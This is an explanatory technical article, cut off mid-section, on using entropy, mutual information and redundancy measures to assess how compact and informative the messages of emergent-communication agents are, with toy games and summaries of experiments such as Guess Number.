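# Measuring how compact and how redundant the messages of communicating AI agents are

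## Agents that invent messages, and the quantities used to measure them

Emergent communication is communication between artificial agents that nobody has taught a language. Researchers give two or more neural networks a shared task, let them exchange signals, and train them on how well they do the task. The signals mean nothing at first, but if training works, particular signals come to go reliably with particular situations, and the agents that receive them act accordingly. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, point out that such a language has never existed before and may lack anything like words or sentences.

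When agents invent their own code, researchers don't know in advance how much information their messages carry. An agent that has to communicate an object's colour might send only the colour or a full description of the object, and both would earn the same reward. Researchers therefore use entropy and mutual information, two quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures how much the messages vary, and mutual information measures how much of that variation is informative to the receiver, both in bits.

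The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic set-up, signalling games, in 1969. In these games, one party knows something that the other needs, and the available signals have no agreed meaning. For decades, people simulated such games with small, largely hand-built agents. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a 1998 simulation by Batali in which a sender turned a binary code for a phrase such as "you smile" into a string of characters, and a receiver had to recover the phrase. Deep learning then revived the subject. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) dates the upsurge to 2016–2018, and Bailey and colleagues trace the deep-learning work to *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016).

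### The two settings

In a signalling game, one sender observes something, such as a picture, and sends one message to one receiver. The receiver then acts, using the message and sometimes an input of its own, and both agents get a reward if the action is right. The most common version is the referential game, in which the receiver has to pick the object the sender saw from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to rebuild the object from the message.

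A very small game of this kind can illustrate all the measures. The sender sees one of four equally likely objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square or a blue circle. The receiver sees only the message and must name the colour. The sender also sees the object's shape, but shape does not affect the reward.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning with a communication channel is more complicated. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error, guided by a reward. In the version that Foerster and colleagues set out, several agents pursue one shared reward over many time steps, and each sees only its own part of the world. At every step, each agent picks an action that changes the world and a message that the others observe but that has no direct effect on the world or the reward. Learning is hard because a useful message increases the reward only if the partner already interprets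 it correctly. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it.

Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, describe the usual steps when agents are neural networks that exchange vectors. Each agent encodes what it sees into an internal state, turns that state into a message, and receives a combination, such as an average, of the messages from the agents it is linked to. It then updates its state, may exchange another round of messages, and acts. Their test task is a simulated road junction on a 7 by 7 grid, with five agents that each have a vision range of one cell.

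In the four-object game the message is the receiver's only source of information, but in a simulated world it often isn't, and this matters a good deal for measurement. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, built a task in which two humanoid robots carry an object by fixed handles and only one of them knows the hidden fact that should guide them. Pairs that sent no messages succeeded 99.9% of the time, since the other robot could feel what it needed to know through its own body. Information that a receiver has without the message is called side information.

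### Symbols and vectors

One of the two forms of message consists of discrete symbols, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Networks usually represent a symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen symbol and 0 everywhere else. A message may be a single symbol or a sequence of them, and for a given length the number of possible messages is finite. For example, a vocabulary of 4 symbols and a length of 3 give 4³ = 64 possible messages.

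A real-valued message vector is a list of numbers, each of which can take any value in a range. In CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, agents broadcast such vectors, and each agent receives the average of what the others sent.

The choice affects training as well as bandwidth. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes an error signal backwards through every calculation that led to the output. A vector lets that signal run straight from the receiver into the sender, and Lazaridou and Baroni observe that the pair then amounts to one large network, with the message as one of its inner layers. Picking a symbol breaks the path. The sender must then learn from reward alone, or from a smooth approximation of the choice that the researchers swap for the real thing after training. (The usual approximation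 is called Gumbel-Softmax, and it has a temperature setting that controls how close it comes to a real choice.)

Foerster and colleagues tried both discrete and real-valued messages. Their method RIAL uses discrete symbols during both training and execution. Their method DIAL sends real numbers with added random noise during training, then at execution converts each number to 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Because the same agents can send real-valued messages in training and discrete ones at execution, a measurement needs to specify which stage it covers.

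### Why compactness matters

The most obvious reason to measure how compact messages are is limited bandwidth. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of warehouse robots that train together in simulation, with full information, and then have to work over local radios with limited throughput. It expresses the bandwidth budget as the length of the message vector divided by the length of the observation vector. Cutting this ratio from 0.3 to 0.05 in existing methods lowered win rates in a simulated combat game. The agents were discarding information without regard to what the task needed. A tight channel hurts performance much less when messages contain only what matters for the task.

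Interpretability is a second reason, but a weaker one than it first appears, because a short code can still be opaque. Two messages are easier to interpret than a thousand, and discrete symbols can at least be listed. But Lazaridou and Baroni discuss a referential game in which agents learned to tell apart photographs from about 500 categories of object. Later researchers replayed the game with blobs of random noise instead of photographs, and the agents did nearly as well, so their symbols could hardly have meant "dog" or "car". Two symbols might have been enough if the agents simply compared the brightness of patches in the two pictures.

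Decoding one code also does not help with the next. When Chauhan and Bera paired senders and receivers from different training runs on a task that each original pair had mastered, success fell from 98% to 14%. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats efficiency and readability as in tension, because agents that settle on sparse, highly compressed protocols do not shape them for human understanding.

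Compactness has been most interesting scientifically in comparisons with human language. Human vocabularies seem to add detail generally only where the gain in accuracy justifies the added complexity. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of kinship terms: most languages separate grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have different words for a mother's mother and a father's mother, because the distinction would add complexity and only slightly improve accuracy. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how linguists measure this tradeoff for colour terms, tense and other domains, using mutual information for both a vocabulary's complexity and its communicative cost.

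Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that neural agents playing a colour game traded accuracy against complexity much as human languages do, and that this depended on the channel being discrete. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, measured how human-like invented languages were by training a model on them and then testing how well it learned human ones. The entropy of the invented text set an upper limit on the score, so a very low-entropy language could not do well.

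### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The capacity of a channel can be calculated without any data, but it doesn't distinguish a good code from a useless one. A channel with four symbols can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per message. Chauhan and Bera used such a channel in a task where two robot arms moved an object and only one arm knew the target. The arms succeeded 94% of the time with a hand-designed sender, 56% with a learned sender, and 49% with no messages. Both senders had the same 2 bits available, so the difference between them must lie in what the messages carried and whether the receiver could use it.

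The standard definitions, which Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from how often things happen. Let p(m) be the share of all situations in which the sender sends message m. The message entropy is

$$H(m) = -\sum_m p(m)\,\log_2 p(m).$$

Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which message the sender will send. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero if the sender always sends the same message and largest when all messages are equally likely. The same formula applies to the sender's input x. In the four-object game, each object has probability 1/4, so H(x) = 2 bits.

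Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once the receiver has the message:

$$H(x\mid m) = -\sum_m p(m)\sum_x p(x\mid m)\,\log_2 p(x\mid m).$$

The inner sum is the uncertainty that remains after one particular message, and the outer sum averages over messages according to how often each occurs. Mutual information is the difference the message makes:

$$I(x;m) = H(x) - H(x\mid m) = H(m) - H(m\mid x).$$

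The two forms always give the same number. The left-hand form is the receiver's uncertainty about the object minus the uncertainty that remains after the message. The right-hand form is the variety in the messages minus the variety that the object does not account for.

### Three codes for four objects

Suppose the sender has four symbols, A to D, and consider three codes that training might produce.

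With the constant code, the sender sends A whatever it sees. There is only one message, so H(m) = 0. The receiver still faces four equally likely objects, so H(x|m) = 2, I(x;m) = 2 − 2 = 0, and it has to guess the colour.

With the colour code, the sender sends A for red and B for blue. Each message has probability 1/2, so H(m) = 1 bit. After either message the receiver knows the colour but not the shape, so two objects remain possible, which gives H(x|m) = 1 bit and I(x;m) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

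The whole-object code gives each object its own symbol. The four messages each have probability 1/4, so H(m) = 2 bits. Each message leaves no uncertainty about the object, so I(x;m) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

| Code | H(m), bits | I(object; m), bits | I(colour; m), bits | Colour named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Whole object | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

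The task minimum is the fewest bits a message must carry for the receiver to succeed. In this game it is 1 bit, the entropy of the colour. A code is sufficient if I(colour; m) reaches 1 bit, and compact if H(m) does not exceed 1 bit. Only the colour code is both sufficient and compact. The constant code is compact but not sufficient. The whole-object code is sufficient but not compact, because half of the information it carries is about shape, which does not affect the reward.

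I(object; m) alone does not show whether messages carry the information a task needs. Suppose a sender uses A for squares and B for circles. As with the colour code, the messages have an entropy of 1 bit and share 1 bit of mutual information with the object, but they are useless for a task that depends on colour because I(colour; m) = 0. A value of I(x; m) means little unless one knows which variable x stands for.

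Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, applied this breakdown to a real experiment. Their sender saw pictures of 64 kinds of object, which varied in colour, size and shape with four values each, and the receiver had to pick the right object from three candidates. They scored the messages on each attribute by 1 − H(attribute | m)/H(attribute), the share of the uncertainty about that attribute that the message removes. The colour code in the toy game would score 1 on colour and 0 on shape. When Ohmer and colleagues made the agents' vision especially sensitive to one attribute, the messages averaged 0.87 on that attribute and 0.47 on the others. Four equally likely values carry 2 bits, so these scores correspond to roughly 1.7 and 0.9 bits. The agents still succeeded in more than 90% of rounds, because a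 partial description was usually enough to distinguish the right object from the two distractors.

Mutual information is also an average, and some messages can be far more informative than the average suggests. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows this by weighting the information in each message by the probability of that message. If the sender uses A for the red square and B for the other three objects, message A identifies the object and removes the full 2 bits of uncertainty. Message B leaves three candidates and removes only 2 − log₂ 3, about 0.42 bits. The average is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits, so a two-symbol vocabulary does not guarantee a full bit per message.

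### Deterministic and random senders

In every code so far H(m) and I(object; m) agree. This holds for any sender that is deterministic, meaning that it always sends the same message for the same input. Once x is known there is then no uncertainty left about m, so H(m|x) = 0 and

$$I(x;m) = H(m) - 0 = H(m).$$

Kharitonov and colleagues rely on this to treat the two quantities as interchangeable for their trained agents. Doing so is convenient because entropy can be computed from message counts alone, without modeling how the messages relate to the inputs.

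For a sender that makes random choices, the equation has another term:

$$H(m) = I(x;m) + H(m\mid x).$$

The last part is noise, variation in the messages that the input does not explain. In the four-object game, a sender that ignores the object and picks A or B by coin toss has a message entropy of 1 bit, the same as the colour code, but all of it is noise. If a sender uses the colour code but picks the wrong symbol one time in ten, its messages are partly noise. A and B remain equally common, so H(m) is still 1 bit, but H(m|x) is about 0.47 bits and the message carries only about 0.53 bits of information about the object. Message entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish the three senders.

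This comes up constantly in practice, because most learning methods need randomness. An agent that never tries a different symbol never finds a better one, so during training the sender typically draws its symbol at random from a set of probabilities, and researchers often add a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out. Kharitonov and colleagues, like Ohmer and colleagues, turn this off for testing and take the most probable symbol each time. Anyone who computed entropy from messages sampled during training would be counting exploration as content. Duan and colleagues go the other way and make randomness part of the message itself: each agent draws its vector from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and width the network computes, with a floor under the width so that the noise never disappears. For messages like these H(m) and I(x;m) are different quantities by design. (With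 real-valued vectors, entropy itself needs more care, since two messages are almost never exactly equal and there is nothing to count.)

A deterministic sender can also look noisy if x leaves out something the sender uses. In the experiment of Ohmer and colleagues, each of the 64 objects appears in 1,500 pictures with different wall colours, floor colours and viewing angles. At test time the sender's message is a fixed function of the picture, so H(m | picture) = 0. But if the wall colour affects the sender's choice of symbol, the same object will get different messages, and H(m | object) will be above zero. The same happens in multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents have memory. The networks of Foerster and colleagues base each message on what the agent has seen and done so far. If x is only the current observation, whatever the agent draws from memory will count as noise, even though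 it may be what the receiver needs.

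## Message entropy and the least a task requires

In the four-object game the receiver had only the message, so the task minimum was the entropy of the colour. Side information lowers the minimum, and Kharitonov and colleagues designed a game, Guess Number, in which the experimenter controls by how much. A program draws a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes eight binary digits to write. The sender sees all eight digits. The receiver sees the last k of them, gets one symbol from the sender, and has to output the number. With k = 5 the receiver lacks three digits, so 3 bits are enough. But the reward is the same whether the sender transmits the three missing digits or all eight, and the sender isn't told which digits the receiver can see.

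### From the sender's input down to the answer

Let x be what the sender sees, s the receiver's side information, o the receiver's output and ℓ the correct answer (the label). Kharitonov and colleagues place the message entropy between two quantities that anyone can compute before training starts:

$$H(x) \;\ge\; H(m) \;\ge\; H(m\mid s) \;\ge\; H(o\mid s) \;\approx\; H(\ell\mid s).$$

In Guess Number the left end is 8 bits and the right end, the task minimum, is 8 − k.

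The step from H(x) to H(m) requires a deterministic sender. Such a sender can give several inputs the same message, but it can't make the messages more varied than the inputs, as a sender that chooses messages at random can.

The step from H(m) to H(m|s) always holds, because extra knowledge can't on average make the message harder to predict.

The step from H(m|s) to H(o|s) requires a deterministic receiver with no input other than the message and s. A receiver that ignores the message and guesses the three missing digits at random produces output with 3 bits of entropy given s, even if the sender always sends the same symbol. The limit on inputs is easy to break by accident in a simulated world with many time steps, because anything the receiver remembers from earlier steps has to count as part of s.

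The last step assumes that the agents succeed at the task. If the receiver is usually wrong, its output need not resemble the answer, and H(ℓ|s) is no longer a lower bound on the message entropy.

### Where the extra bits go

The chain shows how far a code is above the minimum, but it's more useful to know what the surplus consists of. Start by separating the part of the message that the receiver could have predicted:

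$$H(m) = I(m;s) + H(m\mid s).$$

Then split the remainder according to whether it bears on the answer:

$$H(m\mid s) = I(m;\ell\mid s) + H(m\mid \ell,s).$$

Here I(m;ℓ|s) is the mutual information between message and answer, worked out separately for each value of s and then averaged. It equals H(ℓ|s) − H(ℓ|m,s). If the receiver is right every time, the message and the side information together must settle the answer, so H(ℓ|m,s) = 0 and I(m;ℓ|s) is just H(ℓ|s). Putting the pieces together gives

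$$H(m) = H(\ell\mid s) + I(m;s) + H(m\mid \ell,s).$$

The terms on the right are the task minimum, what the receiver already knew, and detail that doesn't affect the answer. Excess information is the sum of the last two. Unlike the chain, this identity holds even if the sender isn't deterministic. A sender that is noisy or alternates between synonyms has a larger H(m|ℓ,s).

In Guess Number with k = 5, a sender that copies the whole number has a message entropy of 8 bits, while the task minimum is 3 bits. The other 5 bits are digits the receiver can already see, so I(m;s) = 5. The last term is zero because the answer is the whole number and no detail of it is irrelevant.

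Image Classification, the other game that Kharitonov and colleagues used, produces the opposite kind of excess. The sender sees a picture of two handwritten digits side by side, and the receiver, which has no side information, has to name the picture's class, which is the two-digit number modulo the number of classes. With 10 classes, only the right-hand digit matters, so a sender that names both digits uses half its bits on the irrelevant left-hand one.

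| Game | What the sender transmits | H(m), bits | Task minimum | Already known | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess Number, 5 digits shown | Three missing digits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess Number, 5 digits shown | Whole number | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Image Classification, 10 classes | Right-hand digit | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Image Classification, 10 classes | Both digits | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

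When the receiver has side information, I(ℓ;m) on its own can fail to detect a perfect code. Suppose the sender treats the three hidden digits as a number from 0 to 7, adds the number formed by the last three visible digits, and sends the remainder after division by 8. The receiver can undo the addition, so it always succeeds, and the message entropy is exactly 3 bits, the least the task requires. But an observer who compares the messages with the hidden digits alone will find a mutual information of zero.

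### When the minimum is out of reach

The sender in Guess Number can send just the missing digits because it sees everything the receiver sees, but in most referential games the sender doesn't. Ohmer and colleagues' sender described one of 64 kinds of object to a receiver that saw three candidates. Given the candidates, the receiver's uncertainty is only log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, but the sender can't see them. If any two kinds of object can appear together, agents that must always succeed need a separate message for each kind, which takes 6 bits. A code of 16 messages, each shared by four kinds, has an entropy of 4 bits and would succeed about 95% of the time with randomly drawn candidates. It would be unfair to count the 2.4 bits by which that code exceeds the receiver's uncertainty as waste.

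*Complementary Graph Entropy, AND Product, and Disjoint Union of Graphs* (Charpenay, le Treust and Roumy, 2023) gives the exact minimum entropy for a single message that must always be decoded correctly. Each possible input is a dot, and a line connects two dots if some side information leaves both possible. Connected inputs need different messages, so an error-free code is a colouring of the dots in which no line connects two of the same colour. The least possible message entropy is that of the lowest-entropy colouring. In the 64-object game, every pair of dots is connected, so the code needs 64 colours. In Guess Number with k = 5, lines connect only numbers that share their last five digits. The dots fall into 32 separate groups of eight, and the same eight colours serve every group, which gives 3 bits.

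According to *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel* (2024), a sender that cannot see the side information can still reach the conditional entropy H(ℓ|s) if it encodes long runs of inputs together and tolerates a vanishing error rate. Without that tolerance, the optimal rate is different, and the general problem is open. Encoding long runs together doesn't suit most trained agents, because agents that describe one object per message get no benefit from it. For them, H(ℓ|s) is a safe lower limit, but some of the excess above it may be unavoidable.

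For receivers that sometimes fail, Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, replace the condition of success with a measure of how wrong the receiver is. Their loss L is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the receiver gives to the right answer. In a game without side information they prove that

$$L = H(\ell) - I(\ell;m) + D,$$

where D is never negative and measures the mismatch between what a message implies and what the receiver concludes from it. Since D can't be negative, the message must carry at least H(ℓ) − L bits. Le and colleagues call a system optimal when D is zero, which is a weaker compliment than it sounds. A sender that always sends the same symbol, paired with a receiver that spreads its bets correctly, is also optimal in this sense.

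### What trained agents send

Kharitonov and colleagues gave the sender 1,024 symbols, enough for 10 bits, so the messages did not have to be compact to fit the channel. In Guess Number they varied k from 0 to 8. In Image Classification they varied the number of classes from 2 to 100, which raises the minimum the task requires from 1 bit to about 6.6 bits.

They trained the agents in three ways. Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces the choice of one symbol with a blend of all of them. If the sender gives symbol i the probability pᵢ, the method adds a random number gᵢ to log pᵢ, divides by the temperature τ, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

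$$y_i = \frac{\exp[(g_i + \log p_i)/\tau]}{\sum_j \exp[(g_j + \log p_j)/\tau]}.$$

During training, the receiver gets the list of y values as its message. Lowering the temperature τ brings the blend closer to a single symbol. Without the random numbers, two symbols with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 are blended roughly 0.52 to 0.48 at τ = 10, 0.7 to 0.3 at τ = 1, and 0.9998 to 0.0002 at τ = 0.1, which is practically a single symbol.

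REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule, uses real symbols. The agents sample their choices, and the rule makes those that did better than average more likely. In the remaining method, the stochastic computation graph, the sender learns in roughly this way, while the receiver learns by ordinary backpropagation. Runs with these two methods included the usual bonus for spread-out choices, which pushes entropy up.

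More than half of the Guess Number runs succeeded with Gumbel-Softmax and with the stochastic computation graph, and about a fifth succeeded with REINFORCE. Only Gumbel-Softmax worked consistently in the image game, succeeding in about 80% of runs. The analysis covers only the successful runs.

In Guess Number the message entropy rose with every additional hidden digit and stayed close to the minimum of 8 − k, although the sender's input was the same in every version of the game. All three training methods gave this result, even with a strong bonus for spreading. In Image Classification the entropy also rose with the number of classes and tended to stay near the minimum, well below the 10 bits available. The sender evidently did most of the classifying and transmitted something close to the class. Kharitonov and colleagues gave the receiver two extra layers to test whether it had been too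 simple to use messages any other way. Entropy went up slightly for three of the seven numbers of classes and otherwise changed little.

In Guess Number, message entropy matched the minimum less closely when the agents sent strings of symbols. Entropy still rose with the number of hidden digits, but it moved further above the minimum as longer strings and larger vocabularies made more messages possible.

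Lower temperatures gave lower entropy in both games. Kharitonov and colleagues take this as a sign that discreteness itself creates the pressure toward low entropy. They argue that the two agents have to agree on every additional message, and that agreement is harder to reach and maintain when the receiver sees near-discrete symbols instead of smooth blends.

They also measured entropy after each pass through the data. Some untrained senders began with more entropy than the task needed, and it generally fell towards the minimum. Others began with less, and it rose. So the codes aren't compact just because senders start with simple codes and never discover richer ones.

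The result breaks down at k = 8, where the receiver sees the whole number. The task minimum is then 0 bits, so the sender could use the same message for every number, but its messages still carried considerable information about the number. To find out whether any of it mattered, Kharitonov and colleagues collected the messages for all inputs, shuffled them so that each receiver input came with a message meant for some other number, and measured accuracy again. Shuffling breaks the link between message and input but leaves the message entropy unchanged, because every symbol keeps the same frequency. Accuracy barely changed, so the receiver was ignoring the messages, and a sender whose messages have no effect on the reward has no reason to simplify them. When digits were hidden, the same shuffle cut accuracy to almost exactly chance, which is one in eight when three digits are missing.

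### Overfitting and adversarial attacks

A channel that passes only what the task needs might also stop a network from learning things it shouldn't. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this in a 10-class version of the image game by giving the training images random labels, so that agents could score well only by memorising the data. Agents connected directly, with no discrete channel, fitted the random labels almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data. Agents trained with Gumbel-Softmax at τ = 10 reached 80% accuracy after 200 passes, and agents trained at τ = 1 stayed well below 20%.

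When only half the labels were random, all the agents learned the correctly labelled half first and reached about 97% on clean test images. Then the direct connection and the τ = 10 agents began to memorise the random half and their test accuracy fell, which did not happen with the τ = 1 agents.

A further experiment supports the idea that the channel was the obstacle. An extra layer just before the channel gives the sender more capacity to memorise, while the same layer after the channel helps only if the necessary information gets through. The layer's position made little difference at the higher temperature, but at the lower temperature the layer helped mainly on the sender's side.

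Low temperature also helped against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in whatever direction most increases the network's error. For an alteration of a given size, accuracy fell least at τ = 0.1.

These experiments varied temperature, though, and entropy only changed along with it. A control channel with a smooth blend but no random noise gave no protection against memorising, and changing its temperature made little difference. That suggests the noise in Gumbel-Softmax training accounts for much of the protection, so the results don't show that low message entropy by itself makes agents robust. A discrete channel also doesn't prevent every kind of overfitting. *Emergent Communication* (2022) separates the training loss in signalling games into an information part and a part for how well sender and receiver have adapted to each other, much like the split in the formula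 of Le and colleagues. In standard settings, only the adaptation part overfitted, and it did so substantially.

### What choosing successful runs does to the result

To enter the analysis, a Guess Number run needed more than 99% accuracy, which allows at most two wrong answers among the 256 numbers. The inequality chain guarantees that such a run's message entropy is at least the minimum or barely below it. Success alone therefore explains why entropy rises to meet the minimum. The open question is why successful runs don't finish far above it.

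Selection could also explain some of that. If agents with richer codes fail more often because their receivers have more symbols to learn, successful runs will mostly have compact codes even if training never compresses them. This is a concern for REINFORCE, where about four in five runs failed. Kharitonov and colleagues found that failed runs had entropies both above and below those of successful ones, which is evidence against this explanation, but they plotted only one failed and one successful run for each version of the game. Their clearest example of entropy falling as accuracy rose comes from a run that eventually failed. It shows that compression can happen during training, but not how much of the overall result it explains.

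When training stops also matters. Kharitonov and colleagues stopped runs once they passed the accuracy threshold, so the results don't show how entropy would have changed with more training. In the kinship experiment of Le and colleagues, agents trained only for accuracy learned one-symbol names for 32 relatives. They began with a few vague names and added more, so the information in their messages kept growing. Le and colleagues kept the version of the agents whose accuracy was closest to that of human kinship terms, and they credit this early stopping with limiting complexity.

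Entropy may also fall for reasons unrelated to the task. *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) describes a simple random process in which each use of a word makes that word more likely to be used again, so entropy falls. The paper compares this process with agents in four environments, one of which gave the full reward whatever the agents did. Even there, entropy fell with longer training (a rank correlation of −0.81) and with lower temperature. Falling entropy during training, or lower entropy at a lower temperature, is therefore weak evidence that agents are adapting to what a task requires.

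The process can't explain why entropy in Guess Number settles near 7 bits when seven digits are hidden and near 2 bits when two are. This match between entropy and what the task requires is the strongest part of the original result. Results also differed considerably between environments. In a game of reconstructing a number, entropy first fell with training and then rose again, perhaps because new words were easy to learn there and kept improving the score.

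### Entropy and resemblance to human language

Compact codes save bandwidth, but many researchers want emergent languages as models of human language or as training data for language software. *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) tests how well an emergent language suits these uses. It trains a small language model on 15 million symbols of the language, resets the layers tied to its vocabulary, and then briefly trains the model on each of ten human languages. The score is the average error in predicting the next token of human text, so lower is better. If training on the emergent language helps, it presumably shares some structure with the human languages.

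The entropy in this work is token entropy, not the message entropy H(m). Token entropy is calculated from how often each symbol occurs in the whole collection of messages. The two can differ greatly. A sender that spelled out the numbers of Guess Number with eight binary symbols would have a token entropy of 1 bit and a message entropy of 8 bits.

Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *ELCC*, collected and scored 73 sets of messages from published systems. Half of the sets used 10 different symbols or fewer, and the median token entropy was 2.8 bits, against roughly 11 bits for typical human text in the same kind of test. Token entropy was strongly related to score, and the sets with the lowest entropy scored worst. The lowest-scoring set came from a navigation game and consisted mostly of the same two symbols repeated, yet the agents that produced it succeeded at the game more than 90% of the time.

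Boldt and Mortensen (2025) searched for the settings of an ordinary referential game that produce the most human-like messages. They ran four successive searches, with 1,171 trials in all, over vocabulary size, message length, the number of attributes in each object, learning rate and other settings. The best languages came from vocabularies of around 10,000 symbols, of which the agents used about 1,000, while emergent communication experiments commonly use well under 100. In the best single trial, each object had 11 attributes with six possible values, the receiver chose among 24 candidates, and messages were 16 symbols long. The three best languages scored better than every earlier emergent language and better than Hindi, whose text had an unusually low entropy of about 7 bits in this test, but they scored much worse than the other human languages.

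A separate search with 411 randomly chosen settings gave a correlation of −0.57 between token entropy and score, so languages with more entropy tended to get lower (better) scores. Entropy appears to limit how well a language can score, and this held for human languages too. Boldt and Mortensen suggest that a model needs a certain amount of information in its training text to become good at predicting other text.

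However, high entropy didn't guarantee a good score. Searching for high entropy directly takes seconds per trial, compared with most of an hour for the full test. It produced languages about as good as the best earlier one, but clearly worse than those found by searching on the score itself. Practicing on uniformly random symbols, which have the highest possible entropy, was worse than not practicing at all. This is a problem for a common ideal in the field, a perfectly regular code, because such a code would produce symbols that look much like these when the objects are evenly distributed.

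The same trials provide a looser check on entropy minimisation. Token entropy and accuracy rose together, but many languages had far more entropy than others with the same accuracy, and Boldt and Mortensen decline to call the pattern minimisation in any strict sense. Their findings don't contradict the Guess Number results, because they measured the entropy of symbols instead of whole messages and didn't compare each game with the least entropy its task requires. Still, it is risky to assume that any successful pair of agents will have a compact code.

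*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many possible colour-naming systems are highly efficient in information-theoretic terms but don't closely resemble any human system.

Low message entropy is useful when bandwidth is limited and the agents already succeed, but even then it means little unless compared with the minimum the task requires. A message entropy of 3 bits is ideal in Guess Number when five digits are shown but far too low when none are. When the aim is a rich language, an entropy close to the minimum mostly reflects how little information the task required. Kharitonov and colleagues apply this to the game with photographs from about 500 categories, where naming the category would take about 9 bits and comparing brightness takes only a few. They conclude that agents will develop richer messages only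 if they face varied tasks that require them. This is consistent with Boldt and Mortensen's searches, in which the most human-like languages came from games with more attributes and candidates than researchers normally use.

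## Redundancy inside a message: spare capacity, synonyms, repetition and length

A code can have the minimum entropy its task requires and still use longer messages than necessary. In Guess Number with three digits hidden, eight messages are enough. The message entropy would be 3 bits whether the sender wrote each message with one symbol or twenty, because entropy depends only on how often each message occurs. Researchers who call an emergent code redundant often mean redundancy within messages, and they use the word for at least four different things.

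### Four meanings of the word

Suppose messages have n positions and the vocabulary has V symbols, so Vⁿ messages are possible. Let x be the meaning a message should convey.

Spare capacity is the difference between the most that the channel could carry and what the sender puts into it:

$$\text{spare capacity} = \log_2 V^n - H(m).$$

Spare capacity is large whenever researchers provide many more messages than the task needs, as they usually do. In Guess Number with three digits hidden, the agents of Kharitonov and colleagues left about 7 of their 10 bits unused.

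Synonyms are different messages with the same meaning. The entropy of the message m given its meaning x, H(m|x), measures the amount of synonymy. If every meaning has two equally common messages, H(m|x) is 1 bit. The value depends on the choice of x. For example, separate symbols for long-haired and short-haired dogs are synonyms if x is the label "dog", but not if x is the picture.

Repetition is overlap between the symbols at different positions of one message. Let mᵢ be the symbol at position i. Then

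$$\text{repetition} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(m_i) - H(m_1,\dots,m_n).$$

The last term is the joint entropy of all the positions, which is simply H(m). Repetition is zero if the positions vary independently, and it grows as one symbol becomes a better guide to the others. (The same formula can be applied to the messages of different agents, which is a separate problem.)

Excess length is the average number of symbols above what the shortest workable code would use. It matters when the sender decides where to stop, by producing an end marker. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, give the length of the shortest code. Rank the inputs by how often they occur, and let the alphabet have a symbols, one of which is the end marker. The input with rank r then gets a message of length

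$$l_r = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{k=1}^{n}(a-1)^{k-1} \ge r\Big\}.$$

With three symbols, one of which is the end marker, there is one message of length 1 (the end marker alone), two of length 2, four of length 3, and so on. The most frequent inputs get the shortest messages. If input r occurs with probability p_r and its actual message has length |m_r|, the excess length is the sum over all inputs of p_r(|m_r| − l_r), where l_r is the length of the message that input r gets under this assignment.

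Two of these quantities are connected. For messages of fixed length,

$$\log_2 V^n - H(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log_2 V - H(m_i)\big] + \Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(m_i) - H(m)\Big].$$

The last bracket measures repetition, and the sum before it measures how unevenly the sender uses the symbols at each position. Repetition is therefore one part of spare capacity, and the total doesn't show how large that part is. Synonyms raise H(m), so they reduce spare capacity. They also add to excess information, while repetition does not.

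### Eight meanings and a channel that loses symbols

Take eight equally likely meanings, numbered 1 to 8, and messages of two symbols from an alphabet of eight. The 64 possible messages have room for 6 bits, and the meanings need 3. Consider four codes:

- The repeating code names the meaning twice, as 11, 22, 33 and so on.
- The code with a fixed filler names the meaning once and then always adds symbol 1.
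- The code with a random filler names the meaning once and then adds any symbol at random.
- The split code sorts the meanings into four pairs. Its first symbol names the pair and its second names the member of the pair.

On a reliable channel, all four codes work perfectly. Suppose instead that the channel erases each symbol independently with probability 0.2, leaving a gap that the receiver can see. The repeating code then fails only if both symbols are erased, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A code that names the meaning once fails 20% of the time. The split code needs both symbols, so it fails to convey the full meaning 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time.

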